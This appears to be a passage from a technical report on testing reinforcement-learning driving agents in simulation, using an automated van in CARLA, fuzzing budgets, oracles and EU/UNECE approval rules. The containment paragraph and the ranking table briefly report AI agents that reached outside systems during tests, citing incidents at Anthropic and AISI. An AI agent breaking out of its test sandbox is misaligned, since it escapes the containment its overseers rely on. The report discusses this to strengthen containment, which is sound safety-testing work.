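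The European Commission also tests for excessive caution. An automated vehicle must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a small branch, and must not disrupt traffic with too many emergency stops. A van that avoids collisions by standing still would fail requirements like these without crashing.

Some official tests in which another vehicle cuts in include collisions that no driver could avoid. The usual validity check would discard these cases, although the van can still brake well or badly in them. The tester should keep them in a separate list and compare the van's impact speed with the reference policy's. If the reference policy hits the other car at 10 kilometres per hour and the van hits it at 40, the van has a fault. Episodes should also run for several seconds after an impact to show whether the van stays where it is.

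If a requirement is hard to turn into a rule, the tester can compare the agent's behavior in related cases instead. Gross and colleagues call this metamorphic testing. In their spaceship example, doubling gravity should make the agent use more thrust. For the van, removing a parked car from the roadside should not cause a collision. A violation shows a fault, but the van may still be unsafe if the tester finds none.

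An oracle takes little compute to run and fairly little work to check. The tester can collect 20 recordings with known verdicts, at least two of each kind, and see whether the oracle gives the same verdicts.

### Repeatable runs and clean resets

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, define a test case as

x = (s₀, key)

where s₀ is the starting state and the key fixes all the random numbers that the simulator will use. With a fixed policy, the same x then always produces the same episode. In CARLA, a key can fix only part of the randomness, so the tester has to record it and also repeat the runs. Running 20 starts ten times each with unchanged keys takes an hour and shows how much the verdicts still vary.

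Each episode should also begin from a clean state. To check this, testers can run the same easy start after every 100 episodes. If the van begins to fail it late in the session, something may be left over from earlier tests, such as a vehicle the simulator did not delete. Restarting CARLA every 100 episodes prevents many such problems. If each restart takes a minute, this takes 24 minutes of a 2,400-episode session.

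Physical tests need containment too. The European Commission allows testers to replace other road users with soft targets if they look realistic to the vehicle's sensors, and forbids tests that endanger staff. For a software agent, containment means a machine that can be restored and a network connection that someone has tried to break out of, given the incidents at Anthropic and AISI. Zhu and Cai point out that researchers have often evaluated recovery only in settings they can reset, but the consequences of physical actions cannot always be undone.

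### Dividing a 12-hour budget

The budget should state the time, money and number of episodes available. At 18 seconds each, about 2,400 episodes fit into 12 hours of CARLA. A reasonable division for the van would be:

| Use | Episodes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Search: random situations at their operating frequencies | 500 | 2.5 |
| Search: two guided fuzzers, 450 episodes each | 900 | 4.5 |
| Repetition: 40 selected failures, ten times each | 400 | 2 |
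| Repetition: 40 random passes, five times each | 200 | 1 |
| Confirmation: reference policies on the 40 failures, five attempts each | 200 | 1 |
| Confirmation: the 40 failures with altered physics, five runs each | 200 | 1 |

Search receives 58 per cent of the episodes, repetition 25 per cent and confirmation 17 per cent. If the failure rates were the same as in Kang and colleagues' experiment, the random episodes would produce about 36 failures. Guided search would add 68 with MDPFuzz and 36 with the diffusion generator, for a total of about 140. The tester needs both fuzzers because MDPFuzz found more failures in CARLA but the diffusion generator found more varied ones. The random episodes also let the tester estimate the failure rate, which here would be 7.2 per cent, plus or minus 2.3 percentage points.

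The tester then groups the 140 failures by behaviour and selects 40 from different groups, because repeating near-copies would be wasteful. The original run should not count towards the estimated failure probability, because its failure is the reason the tester selected that start. If a start leads to failure 30 per cent of the time, ten repeats have a 3 per cent chance of showing no failure, compared with 34 per cent for three repeats.

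Rerunning starts that passed can reveal failures that the search missed. If an agent fails from a given start 20 per cent of the time, it will usually pass a single run, but five more runs have a 67 per cent chance of exposing a failure.

Five attempts with reference policies are better than one because even a capable policy may fail by chance, and a single success shows that the case is possible. The altered-physics runs vary grip and delay within the range measured on the van. If a failure disappears when grip changes by 5 per cent, it may depend on a value that the simulator has wrong. If the company has a second simulator, runs there would be a stronger check.

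Using all 2,400 episodes for search would raise the number of failures found from about 140 to 240. But a team on a track can confirm only a handful a day, so most of the extra failures would not be confirmed right away.

This division suits an agent that fails fairly often. If the van failed in only 0.1 per cent of random situations, 500 random episodes would have a 61 per cent chance of containing no failures. The tester should then move most of the repetition budget to search, or use a surrogate to choose the episodes. If the first repeats almost always give the same verdict, the tester can also run fewer of them.

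### From simulation to the road

Not every test has to run in a company's most realistic environment. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, propose assigning each test case to a suitable combination of simulated and real parts. One test may need only a simple model that treats a car's left and right wheels as one, while another needs a model with all four. They call a result "sufficiently valid" because no simulation is valid for every purpose.

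They also cite a calculation in which one set of scenarios produced 10³¹ possible test cases, which a more careful method reduced to 120 million. At 18 seconds each, even those would take 68 years to run on one machine. The van's testers could study its choice of lane in a simple simulator, test braking on wet roads in a detailed one, and use real cameras for pedestrians who are hard to see. According to Steimle and colleagues, experts now usually choose the test environment by hand and often judge the simulation by comparing graphs.

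The team then repeats a sample of the simulated runs on the physical van. Fremont and colleagues' track study completed about 25 runs a day with eight people. At that pace, the van's team could use 15 runs to repeat five failures three times each and the other ten to repeat randomly chosen passes. If all ten pass again, up to 26 per cent of the simulator's passes could still be failures on the van. After ten such days with no failures among the repeated passes, that limit would be about 3 per cent.

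Assuming labour costs €500 per person per day, each track run would cost €160, excluding track hire. If a suitable computer costs €2 an hour, a simulated episode costs one cent. The company therefore has a strong reason to repeat and sort failures in simulation first.

After the track, the van can drive on public roads with a safety driver, starting with a few streets. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and Cai recommend giving an agent more scope only where there is evidence that it can detect failures and recover safely, and that people can stay in control. A month without a crash is therefore not enough reason to add a new district. The company should also know whether the van noticed its mistakes and stopped safely.

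### Checking repairs and reusing tests

A repair can cause new failures, as it did in Kang and colleagues' walking robot, so the tester needs a set of situations that nobody used for training or search. Running 1,000 such situations for the van would take five hours in CARLA.

Even 1,000 situations may be too few to show whether a repair helped. If a repair fixes 30 of 72 failures and causes 18 new ones, the total falls by 12, but the standard error of that change is about 7, so the drop could be due to chance. Running the old version twice on the same situations shows how many pass/fail results would have changed without the repair.

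Betten and colleagues offer a way to turn past failures into a permanent test suite. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, works as follows:

1. It takes a candidate test from any fuzzer and runs m different policies on it.
2. If all of them fail, it gives the test a score of zero, because the test may be impossible. Otherwise, the score is the share of policies that fail. With five policies, the highest possible score is 4/5.
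3. It calculates two measures of how the policies behaved and uses them to place the test in a cell of a grid.
4. It keeps the test only if its score is higher than that of the test already in the cell.

In four environments, the resulting suites exposed more weaknesses than tests selected with a single policy. Screening the van's 140 failures with five policies would take 700 episodes, or 3.5 hours. Running a suite of 40 tests on each new version would then take 12 minutes, so engineers could do it every day.

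The suite cannot replace a new search. A test that four policies fail can replace a test in the same cell that only one fails, so the suite may leave out a fault that only the van's agent has. Engineers may also start training on the suite, after which a good score means little. Betten and colleagues made all their tests deterministic, so a team using CARLA would have to repeat each test.

Gimitest, Gross and colleagues' tool, makes it easier to build the controls that such tests need. It wraps a simulator's reset function, which begins an episode, and its step function, which carries out an action. A tester can change reset to set starting states that the simulator's normal interface does not allow. The tester can also change step to add noise to an observation, and could use it to delay the observation by 0.1 seconds to imitate the van's delay. The tool also records runs for later analysis.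 In one use, the language model GPT-4 reads an environment's code, finds quantities such as gravity or the length of a pole, and writes tests that vary them.

A team could use Gimitest with CARLA after writing an interface that provides these two functions. But Gimitest does not supply the size of the delay on the van or how often it rains in the town, so those values have to come from measurements.

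### When regulators accept simulation

The European Commission accepts simulation as part of the evidence for approving an automated vehicle, but the evidence "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must conduct or witness physical tests, such as avoiding a stationary car or following a vehicle that brakes sharply. It also chooses the combinations of test conditions, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for a few known cases. Each lane-keeping test lasts at least five minutes, whereas a 200-step episode in CARLA covers 20 seconds if each step is a tenth of a second, as in Pang and colleagues' tests.

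For simulations, the 2022 text lists five properties that make the results credible. The right-hand column gives evidence that the van's company could offer.

| Property | What the authority wants to know | Possible evidence for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do, and its risks | List of covered conditions, such as rain but not snow |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces measured data | Delays and braking distances from the physical van |
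| Correctness | Whether its data and algorithms are sound | Repeated starts and checks for leftover vehicles |
| Usability | What training and experience its users need | Records of the testers' training |
| Fitness for purpose | Whether it suits the conditions of use and the assessment | Paired runs in the van's operating conditions |

The assessment determines the envelope, or range of conditions, within which the simulation may support approval. This is a problem for fuzzers because the extreme cases they look for may lie outside it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* notes that guidelines from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) also call for a justification when simulation goes beyond the scenarios used to validate it. The van's tester could restrict the fuzzer to the envelope, or let it search outside and treat any failure found there as something to check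 in a physical test.

However, the five properties have no numerical thresholds. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls the European rules general and qualitative. It also points out that the existing frameworks assess single models, whereas a driving simulator combines many. If the camera, brake and tyre models each make the van stop half a metre too early, each error may look acceptable, but together they add up to a metre and a half. Paired tests of the whole system would reveal the combined error.

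*A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) explains that a fixed threshold for credibility is hard to set because credibility is a person's trust in the results, which nobody can produce objectively. Engineers can support that trust by measuring how closely a simulation matches reality.

The European Commission (2026) amended its regulation in March, extending it to more types of vehicle and bringing it closer to UNECE's rules. UNECE then adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems are safe through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Their virtual tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and manufacturers must keep monitoring vehicles after deployment. WAM expected the rules to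 take effect in about a month, but a summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

Some details were still under discussion shortly before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. A May workshop discussed virtual testing of vehicles more generally, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points still to be agreed. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) notes that UNECE's earlier framework came without methods or tools for applying it.

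The official rules and the van's specification both call for physical tests, stated requirements and a simulation that matches the conditions of use. The rules also require independent witnesses and a safety management system. The van's specification is stricter about repetition. The European Commission wants test conditions recorded so that others can repeat the set-up, but a fuzzer's user also needs to know how often a failure recurs.

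A simulation can also gain official acceptance without modelling perception realistically. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, checks simulations against physical tests but permits idealised perception, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. A car could do well in such a simulation even if its cameras often overlooked pedestrians.

### Ranking the components

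The table ranks the components by how strong the evidence is that leaving them out makes tests misleading or harmful. The order is a judgement, because the studies used different agents and measures. The last column applies to early debugging, when engineers are still looking for obvious faults in the agent or the fuzzer.

| Rank | Component | Main evidence | Early debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failures confirmed on the real system | Paired tests on cars, robots and lamps | Drop |
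| 2 | Controlled randomness and repeated runs | Verdicts changed in simulators and on a track | Keep, with few repeats |
| 3 | Deployed sensors, delays and actuators | Controlled experiments and a physical model car | Drop |
| 4 | Oracle tied to requirements | Lamp trials with 0 to 240 failures, depending on the check | Keep |
| 5 | Containment and reset | Agents that reached outside systems during tests | Keep |
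| 6 | Budget in time and money | Fuzzer comparisons and arithmetic | Record time only |
| 7 | Whole system with its safety layer | One motorway deployment and one crash investigation | Drop |
| 8 | Feasible inputs with known frequencies | Sound theory, few field tests | Keep feasibility, drop frequencies |
| 9 | Check for new failures after repair | One simulated robot | Use a small test suite |
| 10 | Other actors who react | Mostly reasoning about replayed traffic | Drop |

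A component can rank low and still be important. Traffic that reacts to the agent is last because few experiments have isolated its effect, but without it, cars replaying recorded movements could hit a van from behind whenever it brakes.

For early debugging, the van's engineers could use exact positions, simple traffic and fixed random numbers, and run hundreds of short tests in an hour or two. They would still need a correct oracle and clean resets, because errors in either can look like faults in the agent. If the agent can reach the internet, they would also need to contain it from the first run. They should restore the other components before choosing between fuzzers or estimating a failure rate, because the sensors, the traffic and the time per test can change both results.
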